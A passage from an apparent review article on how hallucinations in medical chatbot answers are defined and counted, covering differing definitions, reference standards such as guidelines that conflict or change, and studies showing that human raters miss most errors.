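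The opening and closing advice is correct. The sentence about prescriptions contains two true statements, but the limit does not follow from how shops sell the drug. The alcohol sentence is hedged but false, since heavy drinking raises the risk of liver damage. The aspirin sentence is true but irrelevant. The answer also omits that the patient should wait at least four hours between doses.

| Definition | What counts against the answer | Hallucination? |
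|---|---|---|
| Uçar and colleagues | Nothing, because it gives no references | No |
| HalluScore, in Alansari and colleagues | Nothing, because the alcohol claim is a hedged "error" | No |
| Confabulation | The alcohol claim, but only if it changes when the user asks again | Cannot tell |
| HalluTruthQA, in Alansari and colleagues | The alcohol claim | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | The alcohol claim | Yes |
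| *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection* | The alcohol claim, as a fact inconsistency | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | The alcohol claim; the prescription inference is illogical but harmless | Yes |
| Morreel and colleagues | The alcohol claim and the prescription inference | Yes |
| *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* | The alcohol claim, the prescription inference and the missing gap between doses | Yes |
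| *Do No Harm?* | The alcohol claim, the aspirin sentence and the missing gap between doses | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | All five sentences, if the question is the only source | Yes |

Raters could dispute some of these entries. For example, some might read the prescription sentence as a false claim about why the limit exists, in which case more of the definitions would cover it. But even if every definition is applied to the same reading of the sentences, the number counted as hallucinations ranges from none to all five, depending on the definition.

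Small edits also change whether the answer counts as a hallucination, for reasons that have little to do with the patient's safety. If the chatbot dropped "I'm not certain, but I think", the answer would become a hallucination under the HalluScore rule, even though a heavy drinker would get the same bad information. If it added an invented reference at the end, Uçar and colleagues would count the answer as a hallucination. If it instead corrected the alcohol sentence, the answer would no longer be a hallucination under Kim and colleagues' definition, but the prescription inference would still count as one under the Antwerp definition.

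### Why Heydari and Alavi could not pool the results

These differences make it hard to combine studies. For their review, Heydari and Alavi searched four databases for work published between January 2018 and July 2026. They found 2,051 records and kept 21, of which only five were empirical studies or model evaluations. The other 16 were reviews, conceptual papers and opinion pieces. Heydari and Alavi chose not to calculate a combined figure because the sources differed in study design, model, healthcare setting, outcome measure and definition of hallucination.

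Differing definitions were one of several obstacles to combining the five studies' results. Even with a shared definition, nobody could have averaged the results, because the studies measured different outcomes. According to Heydari and Alavi's summaries, Kim and colleagues compared models' performance on tests of medical hallucination. A urology study reported how often a system with access to reference documents gave a better response than one without that access, and a pharmacy study reported how many systems overlooked contraindications (reasons why a patient should not take a drug).

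A common definition would still help readers compare studies that do report a rate. The reported rate was 8% for DeepSeek-R1 in Huang and colleagues' surgical cases, and a fifth of the references in one of DeepSeek's scabies answers. A reader cannot tell from these figures whether DeepSeek improved or got worse, because the first is the share of cases with a bad recommendation or rationale and the second is a share of citations.

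### Should the definition be broad or narrow?

The main argument for a broad definition is that an error does the patient the same harm whatever its cause. Someone who takes twice the safe dose is in equal danger whether the chatbot used a wrong dosing figure or multiplied a correct one wrongly. A definition limited to false statements can also miss dangerous omissions. In the pharmacy study, six of the eight systems overlooked contraindications, and an answer that leaves out a contraindication may contain no false sentence.

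Heydari and Alavi also report that Kim and colleagues attributed more than 64% of the hallucinations in their study to faulty reasoning rather than to gaps in knowledge. If that is typical, a definition based only on false statements would leave out the most common cause of hallucinations. It could still cover many of the hallucinations themselves, because faulty reasoning often leads to a false statement.

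One argument for a narrow definition is that it makes hallucinations easier to count consistently. A rater can usually settle whether a reference exists by looking it up, and in the scabies study a public health nursing specialist checked the references without having to judge the dermatology. Deciding whether an omission is "critical", or whether a mistake could alter a decision, takes clinical judgment. Two teams that both count invented references can compare their rates, at least if they elicit the references in the same way. Comparison is harder when they count everything wrong with an answer, because they may be applying quite different standards.

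Different faults also need different remedies, so a developer can't tell from a single hallucination rate, such as 15%, which fault to work on. A developer can reduce invented references by checking each one against a database before the patient sees it. A calculator would fix wrong arithmetic but not an outdated guideline. Asking the same question several times can expose a confabulation, but not a false claim that the chatbot repeats every time. MedGuard's developers trained separate expert models for numerical reasoning, medical rules and hallucinations involving images, among other tasks, before combining them.

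A narrow definition seems better for research, as long as researchers also measure the other faults. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, for example, restricts hallucination to factual assertions and scores each response separately for safety, on a scale from 0 to 3 that also covers omissions. Researchers who record each kind of fault for each answer can still count the answers with at least one, but nobody can recover the separate kinds from a published total.

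Sorting errors into classes only works if the classes are distinct. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* sorts inaccurate output into six classes. It reserves "hallucination" for fabrication and puts reasoning errors "despite accurate source information" in a separate class. But an unsupported claim fits both fabrication, which covers "unsupported or invented content", and over-inclusion, which covers "unsupported or irrelevant information". When it was unclear whether something was a hallucination, the first author decided.

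## What do raters check an answer against when there is no source text?

Raters need something to compare an answer with, whichever definition of hallucination the researchers adopt. In medical studies, they usually use a passage chosen in advance, a named clinical guideline, whatever literature they can find, or their own knowledge. A short passage gives every rater the same text, but it doesn't cover most medical claims. Raters can check far more claims by searching the literature, but they may find different papers and weigh them differently.

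### A passage chosen in advance

Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, gave single paragraphs from public-domain textbooks to LLaMA-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and had it write a question and answer from each one. The formats included true/false, multiple choice, lists and short answers, as well as "inverse" versions, which ask, for example, which drug is *not* safe.

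This produced 5,543 question-answer pairs. Medically trained annotators read each pair alongside its paragraph, scored the pair's relevance to general practice from 1 to 5, and could flag problems. A second annotator independently read 2,501 of the pairs, and two adjudicators settled disagreements.

The researchers counted 1,090 pairs as hallucinated, or 19.7% (95% confidence interval 18.6% to 20.7%). They also report that 98.8% of responses received the highest "plausibility" rating, which is the relevance score relabeled. They conclude that the model's output almost always seems plausible even though nearly a fifth is hallucinated. But an annotator could find a question about blood pressure highly relevant and its answer obviously wrong, so the 98.8% doesn't show that the errors were hard to spot.

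It is also unclear what was counted to get the 19.7%. The paper's introduction defines a hallucination as any content that the paragraph does not support, while its formal definition also includes false, irrelevant and nonsensical content. Annotators left 641 comments and 461 disputes. Their total of 1,102 is very close to the count of 1,090, so the count was probably based on these flags. There were about 43 flags per 100 list questions but 10 per 100 inverse multi-step questions, so a different mix of question formats could have given a quite different rate.

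The agreement figures are also odd. Cohen's kappa for whether a pair was valid averages 0.92, which would be excellent, but Fleiss' kappa is slightly below zero for three of the five question types that have one. Those values are exactly what would result if the two annotators never marked the same pair as invalid.

Even if raters agreed perfectly, checking an answer against the paragraph would show only whether it is faithful to the paragraph, not whether it is factual. As with any source-based definition, a true addition still counts as a hallucination. If the textbook is old, a false statement can also pass. For example, if the paragraph attributes most stomach ulcers to stress, an answer that repeats this passes the check, although a bacterium and anti-inflammatory painkillers cause most ulcers.

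The 19.7% figure is also a poor estimate of how often a chatbot misleads patients, because LLaMA was given the relevant paragraph and was writing test questions.

In a second experiment, Colelough and colleagues asked eight models the verified questions, using six named open models and two of their own. Clinicians compared the anonymous answers with the reference answer, ranked them, and labelled each one good, okay or bad. The hallucination rate fell from 27.1% for a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to 9.3% for one with 70 billion. The paper doesn't identify the one-billion-parameter model, and the smallest of the six named models has ten billion.

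Models that hallucinated less tended to get better labels (rank correlation of −0.71), but with only eight models, the correlation was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.058). The clinicians agreed moderately well on the labels (kappa of about 0.6) but hardly at all on the full rankings. Their agreement on the rankings averaged between 0.06 and 0.18, on a scale where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relationship.

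### A named clinical guideline

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that a professional society or health authority draws up from the evidence. It covers much more than a paragraph and has a date, so other researchers can repeat the check. The heart failure study, *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, used the 2022 guideline from the American Heart Association and two other US societies. Its researchers put the same 108 patient questions to all four chatbots in August 2025, two of which searched the web:

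| Chatbot | Web search during the test | Responses with a hallucination, out of 108 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | 6 | 5.6% |
| ChatGPT | No | 8 | 7.4% |
| Copilot | Yes | 10 | 9.3% |
| Perplexity | Yes | 16 | 14.8% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, Perplexity did significantly worse than DeepSeek and ChatGPT, but no other pair clearly differed. The two chatbots that searched the web had the highest hallucination rates, but they also ran on different models, so the study can't show that searching caused the errors. The reviewers rated every hallucination as low or moderate in severity. None seemed likely to encourage unsafe action or delay emergency care.

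Some of the questions concerned emotional support and the effect of the illness on the family, which a treatment guideline may barely cover. When the guideline didn't address a statement, the reviewers looked for support in other current guidelines and peer-reviewed evidence. They counted a clinically meaningful statement as a hallucination if it contradicted the evidence or if no applicable evidence supported it. The article doesn't report how many of the 40 hallucinated responses were contradicted and how many were unsupported, although a supplementary file lists every case. The researchers acknowledge that some subjectivity remained, particularly where the guideline did not address a statement or the evidence was still changing.

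A guideline also describes standard care. *Position* (2026), a paper about medical AI and treatment outcomes, points out that guidelines do not describe the best treatment for an individual, and that doctors routinely have to reconcile them with new evidence and their own experience. A chatbot that departs from the guideline for a frail patient might give better advice than one that follows it.

### A literature search, or the rater's own knowledge

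The Antwerp raters used both, but Morreel and colleagues did not name the online resources the raters consulted. This approach can catch errors on almost any topic, but nobody else can repeat the check. When a rater finds no support for a claim, the rater may have searched badly or no support may exist.

Even a very thorough search often fails to settle a question. A systematic review gathers all the relevant studies on a question and assesses them together, and Cochrane is the best-known organisation that produces such reviews. In *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025), the researchers turned 16,501 Cochrane reviews into questions, with a language model labelling each conclusion:

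| Label | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 6,499 | 39% |
| Refuted | 3,124 | 19% |
| Not enough information | 6,878 | 42% |

So the most common result of an expert search was that nobody yet knew the answer. This result would probably be less common for the claims in a chatbot's answer, because researchers write reviews about unsettled questions, while patients often ask about basic facts. Still, a rater who can choose only "true" or "false" has no good way to label a claim that nobody has properly tested.

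Raters can check an answer more quickly against their own knowledge, which is probably enough to catch a reversed anatomical mnemonic or a wildly wrong dose but is less dependable for the details of treatment. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) asked nine primary care doctors to write management plans for 200 patient scenarios. The doctors could consult ordinary references, but only 50.5% of their plans fully matched the guidance in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. For specialist cases, the figure was 30.2%.

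Most of the shortfall came from omitted tests, treatments and safety checks, so it doesn't mean the doctors were wrong half the time. Only 2% of the plans contained a major deviation such as an unsafe dose. The grader was a language model, although it had matched physicians' ratings on 89% of a calibration set. Writing a plan is also harder than checking one. But a doctor who would not think to order a test may not notice when a chatbot leaves it out, and a second rater with the same training could easily miss it too. High agreement between raters therefore can't rule out a shared gap in their knowledge.

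### Guidelines that disagree

In January 2026, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency, gave different advice about vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B. According to a comparison by Guideline Central (2026), the Academy recommended routine vaccination from birth. The CDC recommended it for high-risk groups, such as babies whose mothers had tested positive, and left the decision to parents and doctors if the mother had tested negative. For more than 30 years, the CDC had advised a dose within 24 hours of birth, according to CBS News. After a presidential order in May directed the CDC to bring the childhood schedule into line with the new approach, Children's Mercy, a US children's hospital, described parents as confused about which guidance to follow.

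If a chatbot that summer told a parent that every baby should have the vaccine at birth, a rater using the academy's schedule would mark the claim as correct, while one using the CDC's might mark it as a hallucination.

Experts can also disagree when they have the same evidence. *ARCagent* (2026), which describes a system for answering clinical questions, discusses guidelines on ME/CFS, also called chronic fatigue syndrome. NICE, which writes guidelines for England, opposes graded exercise therapy, while the German institute IQWiG takes the opposite position. On cognitive behavioural therapy, two guidelines reach different conclusions from the same trial data. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives a milder example from osteoporosis. US doctors estimate fracture risk with a tool that uses about ten variables, while the tool in German-speaking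 countries uses more than fifty. A patient near the threshold for treatment could presumably get different advice in the US than in a German-speaking country.

A patient with two diseases may fall under two sets of guidelines. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026), Chinese cardiology guidelines recommend four classes of drug for heart failure, including a beta-blocker, while the nephrology guidelines emphasise three classes for protecting the heart and kidneys, without a beta-blocker. If a patient has both heart failure and kidney disease, an answer that leaves out the beta-blocker is complete under the nephrology guidelines but has a serious omission under the cardiology guidelines.

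Outright contradictions may be less common than differences of detail. *When Documents Disagree* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared 102 patient handbooks from 23 US transplant centres. A language model answered 1,115 patient questions from the handbooks, and a model then compared the answers in pairs. The handbooks did not address most questions, and both handbooks addressed the question in only 3.8% of pairs. Of those pairs, 0.2% contradicted each other, but another 20.8% differed in clinically important ways. For example, one centre might allow exercise six weeks after a transplant and another only after eight to twelve weeks. A rater using a single handbook could easily mistake another centre's normal advice for an error.

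When guidelines differ, it makes sense to decide whose guidance applies before anyone reads an answer. Bergamaschi and colleagues built 731 pairs of scenarios on points where the US and international editions of BMJ Best Practice differ. On average, seven of Google's Gemini models matched the US guidance 11.1 percentage points more often than the international guidance. Some answers mentioned the NHS or Britain's emergency number, 999, but still applied American thresholds. A British patient might therefore get American advice written in British terms, and a rater with only a US guideline would have no reason to mark it wrong.

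### Advice that has changed

Guidelines also change. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one example. In 2024, European urologists recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. They dropped the recommendation in 2025, after the drug lost its US approval for that cancer. A rater could therefore judge the same chatbot answer correct or wrong depending on which year's guideline they used.

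Models sometimes repeat outdated advice. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions, each offering the current recommendation, an older one, two wrong options and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. Models did gradually worse on newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at their training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because older guidelines have had more time to be cited. Adding search tools changed GPT-5's accuracy on current advice by between −3 and +6 percentage points. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but also retrieved conflicting documents, which could happen to a human rater as well.

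More recent models still have the problem. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested Gemini models on 630 scenarios built around newly revised guidance, and the models followed the new version 70.9% of the time on average. Web search raised this average by 4.6 points, and supplying the revised text raised it by 15.0. Supplying the old text instead made every model worse.

Vladika and colleagues offer weaker evidence. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once, and its verdict changed on 512 of them. For instance, its 2011 review of long-term antibiotics for preventing urinary infections in children found too little evidence, but its 2019 review found a probable but small benefit. Eight models gave the outdated verdict for 32% to 41% of the 512 questions. But a model guessing at random among the three possible labels would give the outdated verdict about 33% of the time. We can therefore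 infer little from these rates about whether the models remembered old reviews, although many of their explanations did cite them.

An answer can also be partly up to date. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on a total of 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. Models might recommend the new treatment but omit a new restriction on who should have it, or keep the old strength of recommendation.

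Two clinicians assessed 300 answers from a smaller model, in a sample chosen to include many failures. They found 144 incompletely updated answers and judged 61 of them clinically incorrect. The other 83 were incomplete but not wrong enough to fail, a difference that a true-or-false label would not show.

### Answer keys that are wrong

An exam seems to avoid these problems because it comes with an official answer key, but the key can be wrong too. Morreel and colleagues discussed all 23 questions that Bing had answered incorrectly and agreed that three were unclearly written and two were out of line with current literature. One of the weak questions asked when a patient needs renal replacement therapy, such as dialysis. The options used eGFR, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute:

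| Option | Therapy is indicated... | |
|---|---|---|
| a | in any symptomatic patient with an eGFR below 15 | Bing's choice |
| b | only in patients under 65 | |
| c | in anyone with an eGFR below 6 | Official answer |
| d | only when urea is elevated | |

The researchers found that 15 is a common cut-off for starting dialysis, but that there are other reasons to start. They still counted Bing's answer as wrong, because option (a) covers "any" symptomatic patient. But they conceded that the same objection applies to the official answer, which covers "anyone", and they said its cut-off of six was odd. A rater who trusted the official answer could have marked a reasonable explanation as untruthful. The researchers don't report whether they counted Bing's answer to this question as a hallucination.

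Removing all five weak questions would raise Bing's exam score from 76% to 80% (72 out of 90). There may have been more weak questions, because the researchers looked for them only among those Bing got wrong. They would have missed any question where Bing's answer matched a mistaken answer key.

### Supported, contradicted or not settled

A better scheme for chatbot answers could be based on the labels that Vladika and colleagues used for Cochrane reviews. A rater can mark each claim as supported by the evidence standard, contradicted by it, or not settled. The third label covers claims that nobody has tested, claims that the chosen guideline doesn't address, and claims on which equally relevant authorities disagree.

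Researchers then have to decide what to do with the third group, and their decision can change which chatbot looks better. Suppose raters check 200 claims from each of two chatbots:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 170 | 150 |
| Contradicted claims | 20 | 14 |
| Claims not settled | 10 | 36 |
| **Hallucination rate if unsettled claims are acceptable** | 10% | 7% |
| **Rate if unsettled claims are hallucinations** | 15% | 25% |
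| **Rate if raters exclude unsettled claims** | 10.5% | 8.5% |

B looks safer if only contradicted claims count as hallucinations, as in the formula by Liu and colleagues, which treats unknown claims as harmless. A looks much safer under a rule like the one in the heart failure study, which also counts unsupported claims. The chatbots' claims are the same in every row, so a published rate of 7% or 25% means little unless the researchers also report how many claims were unsettled.

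Raters also need to label each claim as the chatbot worded it. The same evidence may leave "this supplement prevents migraines" unsettled but support "small trials disagree about whether this supplement prevents migraines". A rater who marks the second claim as unsettled penalises the chatbot for describing uncertainty accurately.

The third label is also the hardest to apply. Two annotators checked the model's labels for 100 of the Cochrane questions and judged 92% of them correct. A common mistake was confusing "refuted", which means there is good evidence that a treatment doesn't work, with "not enough information", which means there is a lack of good evidence either way. Human raters could easily confuse the two as well, especially if they have only a review's summary.

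## How do raters work, and how many errors do they miss?

The accuracy of a hallucination rate depends on how well raters notice hallucinations, and agreement between raters can't establish that. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) looked for overlooked errors in a set of medical chatbot answers and estimated that a single rater had found only about a fifth of the errors.

### Choices in a rating procedure

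Researchers have to decide who the raters are, what unit they label, whether they may look things up, and how to settle disagreements. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies, published up to July 2025, in which people rated what language models wrote on health topics. In 51 of the studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. At least 47 of the panels had five or fewer members, and 22 of those had one or two.

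Twenty-four studies scored answers on a five-point scale, and 23 used a rubric (a set of scoring rules) that the researchers had written themselves. Another 14 combined several methods, and only two relied on a validated questionnaire alone. Five studies did not define the qualities they were scoring. The limitation researchers reported most often in their own studies was the subjectivity of the raters. Some also reported that raters had too little training or struggled to tell neighbouring points on the scale apart.

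A five-point scale is a poor way to count errors. An accuracy score of 4 might mean one wrong dose in an otherwise excellent answer or several slightly vague sentences, and the score doesn't show where the problem is. The panels also rarely looked for bad reasoning specifically. Only six of the 71 studies scored whether an answer was logically consistent and free of contradictions.

Whether raters judge a whole answer or each sentence matters because a long answer can contain both good and bad statements. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, compared the two methods using 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app, each with one answer from physicians and two from language models. Three physicians rated each answer both as a whole and sentence by sentence. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to 0.90 for sentences, where 1 is perfect agreement.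 Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32, probably because a sentence that looks irrelevant alone may be useful in context. The physicians agreed poorly on whether an answer disclosed risks with either method, and rating by sentence gives them no place to mark a missing warning.

Rating individual sentences took almost twice as long as rating whole answers, at about 460 seconds per answer instead of 239. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences per answer gave similar scores to rating six, at about half the cost. This saving makes sense when the goal is an average score, but a rater who reads only three sentences closely can easily miss an error in the rest of the answer.

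Time also limits how much a rater can look up. For *MedHalu* (2024), raters with at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine had two hours to label 50 answers. They had less than two and a half minutes per answer to read it, decide whether it contained a hallucination, choose the type and mark the hallucinated words, so they could hardly search for evidence on even one claim.

Raters can disagree even when they have more time and a source text. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts compared 100 doctor-written summaries with hospital notes. Each expert spent 30 hours, or about 18 minutes per summary. The final count averaged 2.86 unsupported statements per summary, but the experts had agreed on only 1.55 of them.

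When raters disagree, researchers may take a majority vote, ask the raters to discuss the case, or bring in someone else to decide. In *Performance of large language models as an information resource*, a careful study concerning a menstrual disorder, three reviewers rated each response independently and a fourth settled the discrepancies. None of the four knew which model had written the response. But an error that all three initial reviewers missed would not have come up, because the fourth settled only discrepancies.

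Many researchers do not report how often their raters disagreed. Bologna and colleagues examined 14 earlier studies with expert raters, and only four gave a figure for agreement.

### Why rare errors make kappa low

Cohen's kappa compares the raters' actual agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement they would reach by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Suppose two raters check the same 100 sections of chatbot answers:

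| | Rater B flags an error | Rater B finds no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A flags an error** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Rater A finds no error** | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 84 sections, so Pₒ is 0.84. Each rater flags 10% of the sections. If they flagged sections at random, they would both flag 1% of sections (0.1 × 0.1) and both clear 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so Pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, which is barely better than chance.

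The 84% agreement is high mostly because the raters seldom flag anything. If rater B had marked every section as correct without reading any, the two would have agreed on 90 sections, but kappa would have been zero.

Now suppose the raters still disagree on 16 sections, but both flag 42 and both clear 42. Each rater flags half the sections, so chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.68. When errors are rare, chance alone produces high agreement and leaves little room for improvement, so the same number of disagreements lowers kappa more.

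A low kappa can reflect real disagreement between raters, not just the effect of rare errors on the formula. Of the 18 sections in the table that at least one rater flagged, the raters agreed on only two. That is a concern for anyone who wants to know which sections contain errors.

Other agreement statistics calculate chance agreement differently. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, even if some skip items, and for this table it is 0.12, close to the Cohen's kappa of 0.11. Randolph's kappa, which Bologna and colleagues used, sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible labels, however rare some of them are. With two labels that is 50%, so Randolph's kappa for this table would be 0.68. Their 0.90 for correctness is therefore not comparable with a Cohen's kappa from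 another study.

### What the first raters missed

The shares in the table come from Cecil and Freedman's data. Among all pairs of raters who judged the same section, both raters flagged an error in 2% of pairs, both cleared the section in 82%, and the two disagreed in 16%.

Cecil and Freedman collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, wrote 401 of them. GPT-4.1 wrote the other 140 with instructions to insert a factual error. The set is therefore useful for testing raters, but it cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots make mistakes.

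The 20 people who first rated the answers were eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole, then section by section, with a new section at each line break. In 1,741 of the sections judged by several raters, all of them agreed that the section contained a claim. For 402 of these, they disagreed about whether there was an error. They were unanimous on the other 1,339, but agreed that there was an error in only six of those. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15.

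A low alpha could mean that some raters overlooked errors, that others raised false alarms, or that they had real differences of opinion. To find out, Cecil and Freedman had GPT-5 check the sections too. They then sent 834 sections to a second round of human review:

| Reason for review | Sections |
|---|---|
| The first raters disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 flagged an error | 389 |
| The answer came from the error-inserting prompt, but nobody flagged the expected error | 35 |
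| The first raters flagged an error, but GPT-5 did not | 8 |

Two groups of adjudicators, hired separately from the first raters, reviewed these sections. The 21 medical experts, recruited as general practitioners, relied on their own knowledge, while the 156 fact-checkers had to look for a trustworthy source and quote from it. Usually one person from each group judged each section. The medical experts found an error in 692 of the 834 sections, and the fact-checkers found one in 596.

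Cecil and Freedman could now calculate how well the original labels had done. Recall is the share of real errors that someone flagged, and precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors. They treated the adjudicators' decisions as correct, along with any unanimous first labels that had not gone to review:

| | Recall (medical experts) | Recall (fact-checkers) | Precision (medical experts) | Precision (fact-checkers) |
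|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single first rater | 21% | 20% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-5, median of nine new runs | 67% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, median of nine runs | 59% | 65% | 83% | 81% |

The first raters were usually right when they flagged an error, but they missed about four errors in five. Some of those errors mattered, since in 35% of their initial judgments the medical experts found a mistake that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

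Comparing two raters gives a rough check on the recall figure without relying on the adjudicators. If raters A and B find errors independently, the share of A's errors that B also finds is an estimate of B's recall. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations from how many tagged animals turn up in a second catch. In Cecil and Freedman's counts, when one first rater flagged a section, a second rater also flagged it about 23% of the time. False alarms make this figure too low, and obvious errors, which everyone tends to find, make it too high. It is still close to the 20% or 21% from adjudication.

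If a single rater has a recall of 21% and a precision of 87%, the real number of erroneous sections would be about four times the number the rater flags. This multiplier doesn't apply to the Antwerp rates, because Morreel and colleagues used two raters, who labelled whole exam explanations under a different definition. But a low error rate from a single quick reading may be an underestimate.

Adding raters would help only if researchers considered every flag, including those raised by just one rater. If raters with 21% recall worked independently, at least one of three would notice 51% of the errors, and at least one of five would notice 69%. Under a majority vote, however, at least two of the three would have to notice the same error, so the vote would find only 11% of the errors, fewer than a single rater would. Real raters are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but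 they explain why Cecil and Freedman sent disputed sections to adjudicators instead of counting votes.

### Why the medical professionals did worst

Of the three groups of first raters, the AI researchers had the highest recall and the medical professionals the lowest:

| First raters | Recall (medical experts' labels) | Recall (fact-checkers' labels) |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 35% |
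| Students in medical training | 22% | 23% |
| Medical professionals | 12% | 11% |

The most likely explanation is that the researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals did not have to. A doctor who recognises most of an answer may overlook an incorrect detail that someone less familiar with the subject would look up. However, the groups rated different sections and each had only six to eight members, so the ranking might be different in another study. Still, the result suggests that specialists relying on memory are not necessarily the best raters for finding errors.

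The instructions probably also lowered recall. They told the first raters to expect many or most sections to be accurate. They also told them that checking references was not part of the task, although they could flag a reference they knew to be false. The medical experts' instructions, in contrast, listed references to non-existent publications as an example of a minor error. About a fifth of the sections with confirmed errors had a comment about citations, so the first raters had little reason to look for some of the errors they "missed".

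### The same judge at 2% and 90%

Cecil and Freedman also tested GPT-5 against only the 1,339 sections on which the first raters had been unanimous, without adjudication. It found five of the six agreed errors, but its precision was 2%. Nearly everything else it flagged counted as a false alarm because the first raters had cleared it. After adjudication, the precision of the same output was 90%.

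This is a serious problem for developers of hallucination detectors. If raters miss most of the errors, a detector scored against their labels loses points for finding the ones they missed. A developer who saw only the 2% would reasonably reject GPT-5 and might replace it with a detector that misses the same errors as the raters.

The 90% is somewhat inflated, however, because GPT-5's own flags had helped decide which sections the adjudicators reviewed. A real error that it found was therefore more likely to end up in the final labels. The new runs did not have this advantage, and their precision was eight or nine points lower. Some of their apparent false alarms may have been real errors that nobody had adjudicated. GPT-5 also missed errors that people had found, so it could not simply replace the raters.

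Other automated checks have done much worse. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit of 606 flagged instances confirmed only 284 as hallucinations. Another 235 were the verifier's mistakes, and the remaining 87 came from differences between sources or guideline versions.

### How far to trust the adjudicators

All of these recall figures depend on the adjudicators, who often disagreed. Two medical experts judged the same section in 114 cases and agreed in 81% of them, but alpha was only 0.05. The fact-checkers agreed in 67% of their 203 double judgments, with an alpha of about 0.15, calculated from the published counts. The rare label this time was "no error", because nearly every section under review was already suspected of containing one. The two medical experts agreed that there was no error in only 2 of the 114 cases.

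In one case, the fact-checker and the medical expert disagreed about Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks. A chatbot had told a parent that the infection can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness. The fact-checker found no mention of this on the websites of major clinics and treated the claim as a fabrication. The medical expert considered it a possible complication for some people and marked the section as correct.

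Sometimes adjudicators gave the same label for different reasons, which still counts as agreement in the statistics. One answer stated that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the usual calories. The fact-checker marked the section wrong after finding a hospital document saying that many teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more than other teenagers. The medical expert also marked it wrong, but because of other mistakes, and commented that many children do need two to three times the usual intake.

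A more worrying weakness is that the adjudicators saw comments from the first raters or GPT-5. The medical experts first judged the section without the comments, although they knew that some reviewers had noticed issues. If they found no error or needed to do more research, they then read the comments and judged the section again, "assuming the comments are correct".

With that wording, an expert could accept a mistaken comment without believing it. The experts had already found an error in 65% of judgments before this step, and they found one in another 20% afterwards. In 12% of judgments, the expert had first said that more research was necessary. After reading the comments, the experts called nearly all of those sections wrong and cleared only two. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a compelling but incorrect comment could influence the result.

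This weakness probably doesn't overturn the main finding. If we discard every error that appeared only after the comments, and assume the first raters had found none of those errors, the first raters' recall would rise from 21% to about 27%. The weakness would affect GPT-5's results more directly, because GPT-5 wrote many of the comments.

Another limit is that Cecil and Freedman chose nearly all of the sections because the labels conflicted, so nobody knows how well adjudicators would agree on a random sample. Most of the sections that both GPT-5 and the first raters had cleared also got no further review. Any errors in those sections count as correct text, which would make the first raters' true recall lower than 21%.

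### A good overall rating can hide errors

In many studies, raters score only the answer as a whole. Cecil and Freedman compared the first raters' overall accuracy scores, on a scale from 1 to 3, with the share of sections that contained an error. The correlation was −0.39. More errors went with lower scores, as expected, but the link was fairly weak.

A score of 3 was supposed to mean that the medically relevant claims were accurate. Most answers with three or more sections and a perfect average score had an error in at least one section, and several had errors in more than half their sections. Answers with one or two sections were most often rated "fully accurate" overall, even when every section contained an error.

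Part of this gap comes from who did the judging. The first raters gave the overall scores, while many of the section labels came from adjudicators who had been alerted to a possible error. A first rater who missed an error in a section would also miss it when scoring the whole answer. The correlation therefore can't separate the effect of judging sections instead of whole answers from the effect of a second look. The experiment by Bologna and colleagues held the raters constant, but it measured how well they agreed rather than how many errors they missed.

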